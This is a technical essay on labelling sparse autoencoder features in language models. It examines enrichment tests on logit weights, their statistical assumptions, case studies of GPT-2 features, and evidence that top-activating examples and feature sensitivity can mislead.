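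A weighted version needs a convention for choosing the zero point of the logit weights, such as subtracting the feature's mean weight first, because only differences between the weights matter. This would be easy, since the weights in the tutorial notebook already average almost exactly zero for the features whose statistics 이게될까 discusses.

Bloom and Lin don't mention weighting, and a comment in the notebook describes the logit weights as rankings over tokens. Their scores therefore appear to use equal steps, which leaves them open to the flaw that GSEA's developers removed. Some tokens may have short columns in the unembedding matrix, so their logit weights would be close to zero for any feature. If all 216 members of a set were such tokens, spread evenly across the middle fifth of the ranking, the running sum would fall to about −0.4 before reaching them and climb to about 0.4 after the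 last one. By the approximation above, a score of 0.4 for a set of this size has a p-value of about $10^{-30}$, even though the feature neither promotes nor suppresses any token in the set. A plot of the set's logit weights would reveal the problem, and Bloom and Lin recommend such a plot for every high score.

GSEA can also help check whether several sets score highly because of the same members. The members of a set that come at or before the peak are called its leading edge, and they are responsible for its score. Subramanian and colleagues studied cancer cells with a mutated p53 gene and found one enriched signalling pathway and two that narrowly missed their cut-off. The leading edges contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, and the same four genes appeared in all of them, so the three pathways probably reflect a single result.

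Token sets overlap in the same way. All 2,775 tokens in capitals also start with a capital letter, so they make up 17% of that larger set. If a feature ranked exactly these tokens at the top and ordered the rest at random, the larger set would score about 0.17, with a very small p-value. But the label "capitalised words" would be wrong, and a reader would see this immediately because the leading edge would contain only tokens like "NASA" and "USA".

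### What shuffling tokens assumes

The p-value of 0.083 in the example came from rearranging the tokens, whereas GSEA normally shuffles the labels of the samples. Subramanian and colleagues randomly choose half of the tumours to count as responding to the drug, rank all the genes again, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each sample keeps all its measurements, so genes that tend to be active together still are in the shuffled data. If there are too few samples, their software can shuffle the genes instead. They call this option "not strictly accurate" because it ignores the correlations between genes and may produce false positives, but they still consider it useful for generating hypotheses.

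In *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) are much more critical and advise against shuffling genes at all. Shuffling treats genes as independent draws, so the apparent sample size is the number of genes instead of the number of people studied. The p-value therefore describes what would happen with new genes in the same people, but biologists want to know what would happen with the same genes in new people. Another group had claimed that its gene-based method could find meaningful results without any replication. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that a set may contain only one gene, and nobody believes that one unreplicated measurement of one gene can be significant.

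Goeman and Bühlmann also ran a simulation to measure how often correlation between genes leads to false positives. Each artificial dataset had 10,000 genes in 100 sets of 100, measured in two groups of ten subjects. Genes were correlated only with others in the same set. Goeman and Bühlmann selected the genes that seemed to differ between the groups at the 5% level, then tested whether any set contained a disproportionate number of them. Every positive result was false because no gene truly differed. They tested 500,000 sets for each strength of correlation, and the table gives the share that came out significant.

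| Correlation within sets | p below 0.05 | p below 0.001 | p below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.13% | 0.0012% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.058% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, results that should occur once in a million tests occurred about once in 55. This happens because if two genes rise and fall together and one looks different by chance, the other probably will too, so a set of such genes ends up with many that look different only by chance. The error is greatest for very small p-values, which researchers rely on when they run many tests. Goeman and Bühlmann counted genes above a cut-off instead of using a running sum, so the percentages don't transfer to TSEA, but shuffling breaks the correlations in both cases.

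A feature has no subjects. Its logit weights follow exactly from the stored weights of the SAE and the model, so there is no measurement noise, and the objection about new people has no direct counterpart. The objection about correlation carries over completely. If a feature's direction is random, the correlation between the logit weights of two tokens $a$ and $b$, whose columns in the unembedding matrix are $u_a$ and $u_b$, is

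$$\operatorname{corr}(\ell_a, \ell_b) = \frac{u_a \cdot u_b}{\lVert u_a \rVert\,\lVert u_b \rVert}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between their columns. Tokens with similar columns, as related words tend to have, therefore rise and fall together across directions. GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers, so those 768 numbers determine all 50,257 of a feature's logit weights. Treating the tokens as 50,257 independent observations greatly exaggerates the amount of evidence.

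Even a weak correlation matters in a large set. If the logit weights of $m$ tokens all correlate with each other at $\rho$ and not with the rest, the variance of their average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent tokens. For 216 past-tense verbs and a hypothetical correlation of 0.05, this factor is 11.75, so the standard deviation of the average across random directions is 3.4 times what shuffling would give. About one random direction in twelve would then have an average so high that shuffling would produce it only once in a million tries.

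To fix this, the researcher can draw random directions, compute the enrichment score for each, and count how many score at least as high as the feature. This comes closest to shuffling sample labels, because it randomises the direction but leaves the relations between tokens intact. It also takes little compute, since the same 10,000 random directions can be reused for every feature in the SAE. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space may still be too weak a comparison, because real activations don't fill that space evenly. The researcher could then compare the feature with other features of the same SAE, but if many of them also promote past-tense verbs, a real past-tense verb feature would not stand out.

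### Self-contained and competitive null hypotheses

Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish two null hypotheses that researchers often confuse. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the set differs between the groups. The competitive null hypothesis is that genes in the set differ no more often than genes outside it. A set of modestly changed genes can therefore fail to reach significance in a competitive test because other genes changed more.

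Goeman and Bühlmann prefer the self-contained version. It allows valid p-values from shuffled samples, and for a set with one gene it gives the same result as an ordinary test of that gene. They admit that it can reject too easily. For example, so many genes differ between cancerous and healthy tissue that almost every set will contain one. GSEA mixes the two types. Its running sum compares the set with all other genes, but shuffling the samples produces data in which no gene differs. They suspect that this mismatch explains why GSEA sometimes has little power to detect real effects.

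Goeman and Bühlmann's preference for self-contained tests makes little sense for logit weights. The self-contained null hypothesis would be that the feature has no effect on any past-tense verb. Hardly any logit weight is exactly zero, so a researcher could reject this for almost every feature without learning anything. "No effect" also has no clear meaning for a set on its own, because the zero point is arbitrary. A feature promotes past-tense verbs only in the sense that it raises their logits more than those of other tokens. Goeman and Bühlmann repeat an earlier critic's complaint that competitive testing is a "zero-sum game" among genes. That description is accurate for tokens, because next-token probabilities must add up to one. A competitive score is therefore appropriate for logit weights, provided that the null distribution comes from something better than shuffled tokens.

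### Testing 5,000 features at once

To keep their plots manageable, Bloom and Lin analyzed only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, those whose logit weights have the longest right tails. This doesn't bias a token-shuffling test, because a feature's skewness is the same whichever tokens belong to the set. But the results cover only one fifth of the SAE's features, selected because they appear to promote particular tokens.

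Testing 5,000 features against the five sets of text patterns makes 25,000 tests. If every null hypothesis were true, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce 25,000 × 0.05 = 1,250 positive results. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests to get 0.000002, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Verifying such a small p-value by shuffling would take at least 500,000 shuffles. Subramanian and colleagues used a correction with the same aim in an early version of their method, but it was so strict that many analyses found no significant sets. They switched to the false discovery rate because they wanted hypotheses to follow up, and listed every set with an estimated rate of up to 25%.

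For $M$ tests and a target false discovery rate $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(M)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/M$.
3. Report the tests with the $k$ smallest p-values as positive.

For five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.025, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30 and a target of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one below its limit, so $k$ is 3. The first three tests count as positive, including the second, even though its p-value of 0.025 is above its limit of 0.02.

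To see why the procedure works, suppose it reports 2,000 of the 25,000 tests as positive. The largest p-value among them can be at most 2,000 × 0.05 / 25,000 = 0.004. Even if all 25,000 null hypotheses were true, only about 100 p-values would fall below 0.004 by chance, which is 5% of 2,000. The 5% guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Tests on overlapping token sets are not independent, so the actual share of false positives could vary a good deal around 5%.

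GSEA instead estimates the false discovery rate from its shuffled data. It first divides each score by the average score that shuffling gives for the same set, treating positive and negative scores separately, to make scores comparable across sets of different sizes. It then divides the share of shuffled scores above a given value by the share of real scores above it. If 2% of the shuffled scores and 20% of the real ones are above 1.8, the estimated false discovery rate at 1.8 is 10%.

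Neither method can fix p-values that come from the wrong null distribution. If 25,000 token tests were as miscalibrated as the tests on Goeman and Bühlmann's simulated sets with a correlation of 0.5, about 450 of them would have p-values below one in a million even with no real enrichment, and Benjamini–Hochberg would report all of them as significant.

### Significant scores that mean little

Set size strongly affects which scores are significant. The next table shows the equal-step approximation for GPT-2's vocabulary, assuming shuffled tokens.

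| Token set | Tokens | Score at p = 0.05 | Score at p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a space | 33,135 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Starts with a capital | 16,777 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| All capitals | 2,775 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| All digits | 1,691 | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Punctuation | 529 | 0.053 | 0.115 |
| Past-tense verbs | 216 | 0.083 | 0.179 |

For tokens that start with a space, a score of 0.025 is enough for a p-value of one in a million. A feature would reach that score if 51% of these tokens and 48.5% of all others were in the top half of its ranking. With bell-shaped distributions, this corresponds to a difference in average logit weight of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to justify labeling a feature "starts with a space". Nearly any direction probably separates two groups this large by that much, so almost every feature could be significant for this set, with either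 higher or lower weights on these tokens than on the others.

A score close to 1 can mislead in another way. Suppose a feature promotes all past-tense verbs and past participles equally, and ranks these 2,223 tokens above the rest of the vocabulary. The 216 tokens that NLTK classed as past-tense verbs are spread evenly among them. By the end of the 2,223, the walk has passed the whole set and 2,007 other tokens. The running sum divides those 2,007 by the roughly 50,000 tokens outside the set, which gives only 4%, so the score for "past-tense verbs" is 0.96 even though fewer than 10% of the top-ranked tokens belong to the set. A high score for a small set therefore shows that the feature ranks the set's members high, but not that the tokens it ranks high are members, which is what a reader would normally take the label to mean.

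Reporting the score and the share of set members among the top 20 or 100 tokens alongside any p-value addresses both problems in practice. The score and the share have no sampling error because a feature's logit weights, unlike a gene's activity, are known exactly.

### What Bloom and Lin left out

Bloom and Lin calculated the scores but no p-values or false discovery rate, and they set no threshold for significance. They labelled the three highest-scoring features for each set and looked at some of them individually. In the description of the method they write that such rigour wasn't yet appropriate, and in the appendix they write that they were short of time and that anyone applying the test at scale should add the missing step. Lack of time is the weaker reason, because with equal steps and shuffled tokens the null distribution depends only on the size of the set, so five distributions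 would have covered all 25,000 tests. But those p-values would have been far too small, for the reasons above, and might have made the results look firmer than they were.

They noticed that some sets scored higher than others across features, and doubted that size was the cause, since features didn't score highest on the smallest verb sets. The approximation supports that doubt. Chance produces an average score of about 0.04 for a set of 216 tokens and about 0.01 for one of 2,007, a difference too small to matter among high scores. Similarity between a set's members is a more plausible cause. If all forms in "-ing" have similar columns in the unembedding matrix, they will move up or down the ranking together for any direction, and some of 5,000 features will have nearly all of them at the top. Dividing each score by the average score of random directions for the same set would show how much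 of the difference this similarity explains.

Bloom and Lin's description of their main plot also contains a mistake. They call it a Manhattan plot, a type of chart from genetics that gives each item a position on the horizontal axis and usually shows $-\log_{10}$ of its p-value on the vertical one. They describe their vertical axis as $-\log_{10}$ of the enrichment score (ES) and say that elevated points are statistically significant. But on that axis a perfect score of 1 would be at zero, below a weak score of 0.1. The tutorial notebook that 이게될까 reproduces uses $-\ln(1 - \mathrm{ES})$ for its scatter plots, which puts high scores at the top. With this formula, 0.5 becomes 0.7, 0.95 becomes 3.0 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The notebook uses a separate function for the Manhattan plot, so it doesn't show which formula that plot uses, but something like $-\ln(1 - \mathrm{ES})$ is far more likely.

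With the second formula, the height of a point shows the size of the effect rather than its significance, because $1 - \mathrm{ES}$ isn't a p-value. For tokens that start with a space, a score of 0.05 would appear almost at the bottom of the plot, even though its p-value under shuffling would be about $3 \times 10^{-25}$. Effect size is the more useful quantity for sets as large as these.

In the copy of the notebook that 이게될까 published, the loop that should load a separate SAE for each of the model's 12 layers requests the SAE for layer 0 every time, so a user who selects layer 8 sees features from layer 0. Anyone repeating the analysis should check this line. The error probably doesn't affect the published results. The notebook's introduction names an older library than the one its code loads, which suggests that somebody rewrote the loading code after the post came out.

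The documentation of SAELens, a software library for training and analysing SAEs, still lists the notebook among its tutorials. Bloom and Lin suggested using existing GSEA software to run the test on a larger scale, and such software also provides the missing statistics. The Python package GSEApy, for example, returns a normalised score, a p-value and a false discovery rate for every set, according to its *Developmental Guide*. This would save some programming, but a single list of logit weights contains no samples whose labels the software could shuffle, so it could only shuffle the tokens. A researcher who wants a null distribution that accounts for the similarity between tokens therefore has to supply the random directions separately.

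## Six GPT-2 features seen through both methods

Bloom and Lin ran their test on features that already had dashboards on Neuronpedia, so *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* includes six features with both kinds of evidence. All six come from the SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Bloom and Lin picked them for an unusual histogram of logit weights or a high enrichment score, so the cases can show how each method goes wrong but not how often.

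### Spaces and capitals

On Neuronpedia, the tokens that feature 4467 promotes most include "nor", "facebook", "sorry" and "john", and those it suppresses most include " Clause", " Coalition" and " Labour". Bloom and Lin couldn't readily tell from the dashboard what the feature does. They then split the histogram of logit weights by whether a token starts with a space, which made it clear that the feature promotes tokens without a leading space. The lists already showed this pattern, since all ten of the most suppressed tokens start with a space and none of the ten most promoted ones does, but someone looking for a common meaning can easily overlook a space.

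The lists don't show how much the leading space and the capital letter each matter for feature 4467, because the ten promoted tokens are also all in lower case and the ten suppressed ones all start with a capital. Bloom and Lin use the name partition features for features like this, which somewhat promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the rest. In the clearest examples, the histogram has two humps, which correspond to different combinations of leading space and capital letter. To separate the two effects for feature 4467, one would have to compare all four combinations, including " labour" and "Labour".

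Feature 89 appears to promote all-capital tokens in general, although a reader of its dashboard would probably label it more narrowly, because the tokens it promotes most consist of two capital letters after a space. It had one of the highest scores for the set of all-capital tokens, and the histogram showed that it promotes many that don't fit the two-letter description. Bloom and Lin went back to the feature's activations and found that it also improved the model's predictions just before such tokens.

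Bloom and Lin couldn't have told from the score alone whether the feature responds to all-capitals tokens in general or only to two-letter ones, because the all-capitals set includes the two-letter tokens and there was no separate set for them. A researcher could remove the two-letter tokens from the set and run the test again. If the score stayed high, the broader label would be right.

### Verb forms

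Feature 5382 had the highest enrichment score of all, for the set of tokens that the NLTK tagger had classed as "-ing" forms of verbs. On the dashboard, the ten tokens it promoted most were also "-ing" verbs, with no narrower theme. The histogram showed that the feature didn't promote some members of the set, but these were tokens like " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had wrongly classed as verbs.

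The tagger's errors support a label about verbs over one about spelling, because a feature that promoted any token ending in "ing" should have promoted "String" too. The errors also lower the score. If 5% of a set's members are errors that rank far down the list, the score can't exceed about 0.95, even if the feature ranks every real member above all other tokens.

Feature 18006 scored high for both past participles and past-tense verbs. These forms usually share a spelling, and a closer look didn't settle which one the feature favours. Bloom and Lin suggest looking at verbs whose forms differ, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", but they didn't do so. The comparison would take little work because the logit weights already exist. If "began", "saw" and "took" consistently ranked above "begun", "seen" and "taken", the feature would favour the past tense. Without that comparison,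 the most specific label the evidence supports is "past forms of verbs".

### Names and gender

Bloom and Lin plotted each feature's score for 300 common boys' names against its score for 300 common girls' names. Some features scored high on both and probably promote names in general. Feature 2896 scored much higher for boys' names than for girls' names, and Bloom and Lin gave it the heading "A Patriarchy Feature?".

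After trying variations of several prompts on Neuronpedia, Bloom and Lin concluded that the feature often fires on punctuation that follows a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". It isn't really a name feature, and the common boys' names were not its most promoted tokens. The top ten on Neuronpedia do include "Rodrigo", "Theodore" and "Roger", but also "Mr" (with and without a leading space), "businessman", "preacher" and "rapper". Nine of the ten most suppressed tokens refer to women or their bodies, among them "girls", "womb", "sisters" and "moms", and the tenth is "redients", a piece of "ingredients". Bloom and Lin note that the two ends of a ranking seldom both make sense.

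The feature's association with boys' names was real, so no correction for chance would have removed it. The label would still have been wrong, because boys' names are only part of what the feature promotes. Sets of male titles, male occupations and words for women would have revealed the wider pattern, but the library didn't contain them.

Feature 18206 was far out on the girls' side, and its label needed less revision. Bloom and Lin looked at the promoted tokens outside the set and found " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn". These girls' names were missing from the list of 300, which made the feature look less specific than it was.

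The activations were harder to explain. The feature often fires on female names, especially strongly on the second token of a name that the tokenizer splits in two. The tokenizer splits "Carole" into " Car" and "ole", and the feature fires on "ole". It doesn't fire on "ole" alone, but it fires on " Carol", which is a single token. The feature therefore seems to respond to the whole name, which the model has to assemble from its pieces in earlier layers.

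### Concepts that no set contains

Bloom and Lin could catch a wrong label for feature 2896 because the feature had scored high on a set in their library. A feature whose concept isn't in the library gets no high score, so it gets no attention. Bloom and Lin use the histogram of one such feature, number 6649, as a typical example, with a bell-shaped bulk and a few outliers on the right. On the dashboard, a reader can see that the outliers suggest statistics, but none of the eleven sets is about statistics.

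The shape of the histogram can help find such features, since it doesn't depend on any set. Bloom and Lin used three measures: the standard deviation, the skewness (whether the longer tail is on the right or the left) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Partition features have a large standard deviation and light tails. Features with very heavy tails promote a few specific tokens, and the most extreme ones seem to promote closing brackets or quotation marks. Features with a long left tail may be better understood by what they suppress. These measures help identify features worth examining, but Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds and didn't count the features of each type.

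They also propose two ways to build a larger library. One is to have a language model read the promoted tokens of many features and list the sets it recognises. The other is to take sets from an SAE trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer, where they had already found features for different groups of digits. But such an SAE would group tokens with similar vectors. GPT-2 also uses these vectors for its output, so shuffling tokens would exaggerate the significance of the results even more than it does for hand-made sets.

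### The direct path and the shared embedding

Even a perfect library can only describe what the logit weights measure. GPT-2 keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to it. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and this SAE reads the vector just before layer 8, so four layers are still to come. If a feature with direction $d$ fires with strength $f$, its total effect on the next token's logits is, leaving out the final rescaling,

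$$\Delta \text{logits} = f\, d\, W_U + \sum_{l=8}^{11} \Delta_l W_U$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the change in what layer $l$ adds because the feature was present in the residual stream. Logit weights give only the first term. The other four depend on the text and can strengthen the direct effect, cancel it or promote quite different tokens.

Attention also lets later layers copy information forward from one position in the text to another. A feature that fires on a comma may therefore mainly affect the prediction of a word ten tokens later, and its logit weights would not show this. Bloom and Lin list such features as an open question, along with how much a feature's direct effect can differ from its total effect.

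Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured the total effect on the output more directly. They ran a model on 32 short random passages, forced a feature to a high activation, and recorded which tokens' logits rose most on average. This takes more compute than a matrix multiplication, but it includes the effects of later layers. The resulting labels described what the model writes under a feature's influence about as well as labels from logit weights did. For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, a judge matched the label to the right text in 54.9% of cases, compared with 56.5% for logit weights and 33% for guessing. Logit weights are therefore still informative even though they leave out the later layers, but labels from both methods often failed.

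GPT-2 adds a complication of its own because its embeddings are tied. When the model reads token $t$, it starts with a vector $e_t$, the token's embedding. It uses the same $e_t$ at the end as the column of $W_U$ that scores $t$ as the next token. Suppose a feature merely records that the current token is " Carol", and its direction simply points along that token's embedding. Its logit weight for " Carol" would then be

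$$\ell_t = \frac{e_t}{\lVert e_t \rVert} \cdot e_t = \lVert e_t \rVert$$

which is the highest value that any direction of length 1 can give this token. The dashboard would show " Carol" among the promoted tokens even though hardly any text continues "Carol" with another "Carol".

This could explain feature 18206. It fires on girls' names and its logit weights favour them too, so those weights may reflect what the feature recognises rather than what it predicts. Bloom and Lin say that tied embeddings make this case unclear. The same explanation fits the Gemma-2 feature that fires on "primary". Gemma-2 also has tied embeddings, and the feature's highest logit weights are for spellings of "primary", although amplifying the feature makes the model write "school".

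A simple check is to compare the tokens a feature fires on with the tokens it promotes. If they are the same, the promoted tokens may just echo the input. Feature 2896 often fires on punctuation and promotes words like "Mr" and "businessman", so an echo is unlikely. The labels on Neuronpedia for feature 5382 mention technical and programming terms, which don't look like an echo of "-ing" verbs either.

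Liu and Deng provide broader evidence by comparing models with and without tied embeddings. They looked for features whose ten most promoted tokens form a coherent group. In the two Gemma-2 models, which have tied embeddings, such features were common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output embeddings, they were almost absent from the early layers but made up more than half of the features in the last. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder weights with its input embeddings, they found many coherent features in the early layers and very few after the first third. This suggests that early features in Llama mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly predict them. The same is probably true of Gemma-2, but tied embeddings make its early features look as if they predict tokens too.

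Gur-Arieh and colleagues found another sign that a list meant to describe a feature's output was often a good guide to its input. They tried to activate "dead" Gemma-2 features, which had never fired on Neuronpedia's sample of text, using prompts made from the tokens and descriptions that their output-based methods had produced. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream. Of all the revived features, 73% fired on a prompt with only a start marker and one token.

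### How many features a token list can describe

Liu and Deng's count depends heavily on the cut-offs used. They required a feature's top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect to be concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. Their figure of about a quarter comes from median cut-offs, but they also tried looser and stricter ones.

| Cut-offs | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
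|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (25th percentile) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| Median | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Strict (75th percentile) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

A language model that saw only the top five tokens largely agreed with the classification at the median cut-offs. But Liu and Deng showed it only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three, so the agreement doesn't cover the many features that passed one or two.

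The criteria also favour features that promote variants of one word, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust". Features 4467 and 2896 would probably fail, since "nor" and "facebook" are spelled very differently, as are "Rodrigo" and "businessman". An enrichment test can describe these features if it has the right set. Such tests may therefore be able to describe a larger share of features than the table suggests, but nobody has measured that share with a large library.

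In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) used weights to predict which tokens activate a feature. They studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what one part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Their method, WeightLens, compares a feature's encoder weights with the input embeddings and picks out tokens whose scores are extreme outliers. It also collects tokens from strongly connected features in earlier layers. Then it runs each candidate through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

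This gave a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The difference from Liu and Deng's figures is weak evidence of which method is better, because WeightLens counts tokens that activate a feature, not tokens the feature promotes, and the features come from a different kind of network. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had no comparable check for promoted tokens, which they call potentially noisy and treat as optional.

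The features without a confirmed description mostly depend on context. Feature 2896 would probably be one of them if it were in a transcoder, since a comma activates it only after "he" or "his". Descriptions from WeightLens also did worse than descriptions from activating examples on a measure close to specificity. A token can reliably activate a feature that also fires in many other situations, and reading the weights won't reveal those situations.

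### Putting both on one page

Bloom and Lin proposed combining the methods. Researchers would compile a long list of token sets, test every feature against every set, and estimate the false discovery rate. They would show the significant sets next to the feature's dashboard and could also give them to the language model that writes the label. Bloom and Lin expect the tests to cost less than automatic labelling, but not to replace it.

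The labels on Neuronpedia show what such a combination could add. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini each labelled these four features from their activations.

| Feature | Label by GPT-3.5 | Label by GPT-4o mini | What the feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4467 | "paragraph separators that come in pairs" | "numerical values or dates within the text" | tokens without a leading space |
| 89 | "numerical values in a specific format" (and more) | "specific numerical data and monetary values" | all-capital tokens |
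| 5382 | "instances related to advanced technology and technical terms" | "terms associated with programming concepts and discussions" | "-ing" forms of verbs |
| 2896 | "mentions of current events and people" | "punctuations and formatting symbols indicative of written text structure" | words associated with men |

None of the eight labels describes what the feature promotes. Some may still be right about when the feature fires, which could help explain what it promotes. The first word after a paragraph break has no space before it, which would explain why a feature that fires on paragraph breaks promotes tokens without a leading space. Numbers often come before units and abbreviations in capitals, as in "500 MB" or "10 AM", which would fit feature 89. These are guesses, but a user could test them on Neuronpedia in a few minutes. GPT-4o mini's label for feature 2896 includes the punctuation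 but not the male pronoun before it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a similar combination, but used the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses instead of significant sets. They gave GPT-4o mini five activating passages and the 50 tokens the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. To check a label, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly on average. For SAEs on Gemma-2's residual stream, 66.9% of the combined labels passed, compared with about 57% of labels from activating passages alone. Tied embeddings may account for part of this gain, because with them the tokens a feature promotes often also activate it.

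They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating passages did. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed tests of both input and output, so the two methods are probably less compatible for a typical feature than in this sample.

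A combined label can contain several separate descriptions. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked a language model to merge the descriptions into one summary, the summary did worse on every test than the other combinations. Placing the descriptions side by side worked best for predicting what the model writes. For feature 89, that would mean one statement about numbers and another about capitals.

Passing significant sets to a labelling model also carries a risk. If the only set listed for feature 2896 were boys' names, the model would very likely output "male names", and two methods would then appear to have confirmed that label. Set members that the feature didn't promote, and promoted tokens that weren't in the set, corrected the reading of several of these features. A labelling model should get both lists along with the set's name, so that its input includes tokens such as "Mr" and "businessman".

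## Features whose strongest examples mislead

A feature's logit weights cover the whole vocabulary, so a researcher can see which boys' names the feature fails to promote. But its top-activating examples come from one collection of text and include none of the passages the feature misses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly such examples can mislead, two years before Anthropic published its first SAE dashboards.

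### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by the 768 activations in BERT's last layer at a marker placed before the sentence. The 624,712 sentences came from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. To interpret a neuron, they sorted the sentences from one source by the neuron's activation and read the top ten.

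The Quora sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly ask what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from the question-answering passages open with a date, including one about a pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters take something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron confidently, but the other two lists would have contradicted that label.

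To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. They knew the source of the sentences, but not whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random draw. Two people looked for patterns in each set. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a similar length, as long as at least three sentences shared it.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
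|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, since random sentences seldom had any. But the top sentences for random directions had patterns as often as those for neurons, so a pattern in the top ten sentences is no evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything. The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

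An invented neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is about 5 for questions about songs, 4 for sentences that open with a date, and 3 for sentences in which someone takes an object out of a pocket. Song questions would fill the top-ten list from Quora, since ten sentences are only 0.006% of that collection. An encyclopedia has no such questions, so sentences that open with a date would fill its list, and sentences about pockets would fill the list from novels. Each list would show only one kind of sentence, although the neuron responds to all three. For the real neurons, choosing the list with the highest activations would not always have resolved the disagreement, because the top-ten ranges overlapped for 38% of the pairs of sources.

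The sources differed enough that a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy from the activations which source a sentence came from. The sentences within each top-ten list resemble each other for another reason, which is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about a song lies far out in some direction, other questions about songs will lie there too. The most atypical 1% of Quora questions also filled 48% of all top-ten places, but this wasn't the main cause of the illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most atypical 10%. Some of the patterns may have existed only in the annotators' minds, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

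The 80% figure doesn't transfer to SAE features. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, while an SAE feature is off nearly all the time and has less room for unrelated meanings. But Neuronpedia selects the strongest examples for a feature's page in the same way, from a single sample of text, so another sample could have produced different examples.

### Occurrences on which a feature stays silent

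A label can fit every example even when the feature misses most occurrences of the concept. Suppose a concept occurs 10,000 times in a collection of text, and a feature fires strongly on 100 of those occurrences and on nothing else. All 100 firings fit the label, so the specificity in this sample is 100%, but the sensitivity is 1%. A feature that fired on all 10,000 could have the same top examples. Its activation density would be higher, but a reader would need to know how common the concept is to tell which density to expect.

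Measuring sensitivity requires finding occurrences of the concept without using the feature. This is easy for Arabic script and hard for most other labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and presented features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They showed that strong firings fitted these labels, but they didn't report sensitivity. Two months later, in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept and rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The bridge was too rare to test. For the other three concepts, they took the highly rated snippets and counted each one as a success if the feature fired anywhere in it.

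Even by this generous standard, the features did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature missed a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. Turner and colleagues sometimes found other features that covered part of what these missed, such as one that fires close to the word "brain". They concluded that one feature's sensitivity doesn't show how well the SAE as a whole represents a concept.

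The label may also have been too broad. Most of the examples that Templeton and colleagues print for the brain sciences feature come from people discussing what to read or study. "Conversations about learning neuroscience" would fit these examples at least as well as "brain sciences", and under that label the passage about nerve fibres wouldn't count as a miss.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by not using a label at all. Their method has four steps:

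1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random draw that favours strong firings. Each passage has up to ten tokens on either side of the firing.
2. Show these passages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep what the examples have in common and vary only as the examples do.
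3. Run ten of the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Report the share of new texts on which the feature fires as its sensitivity.

When the researchers added automatically written labels to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think the labels were sometimes too general.

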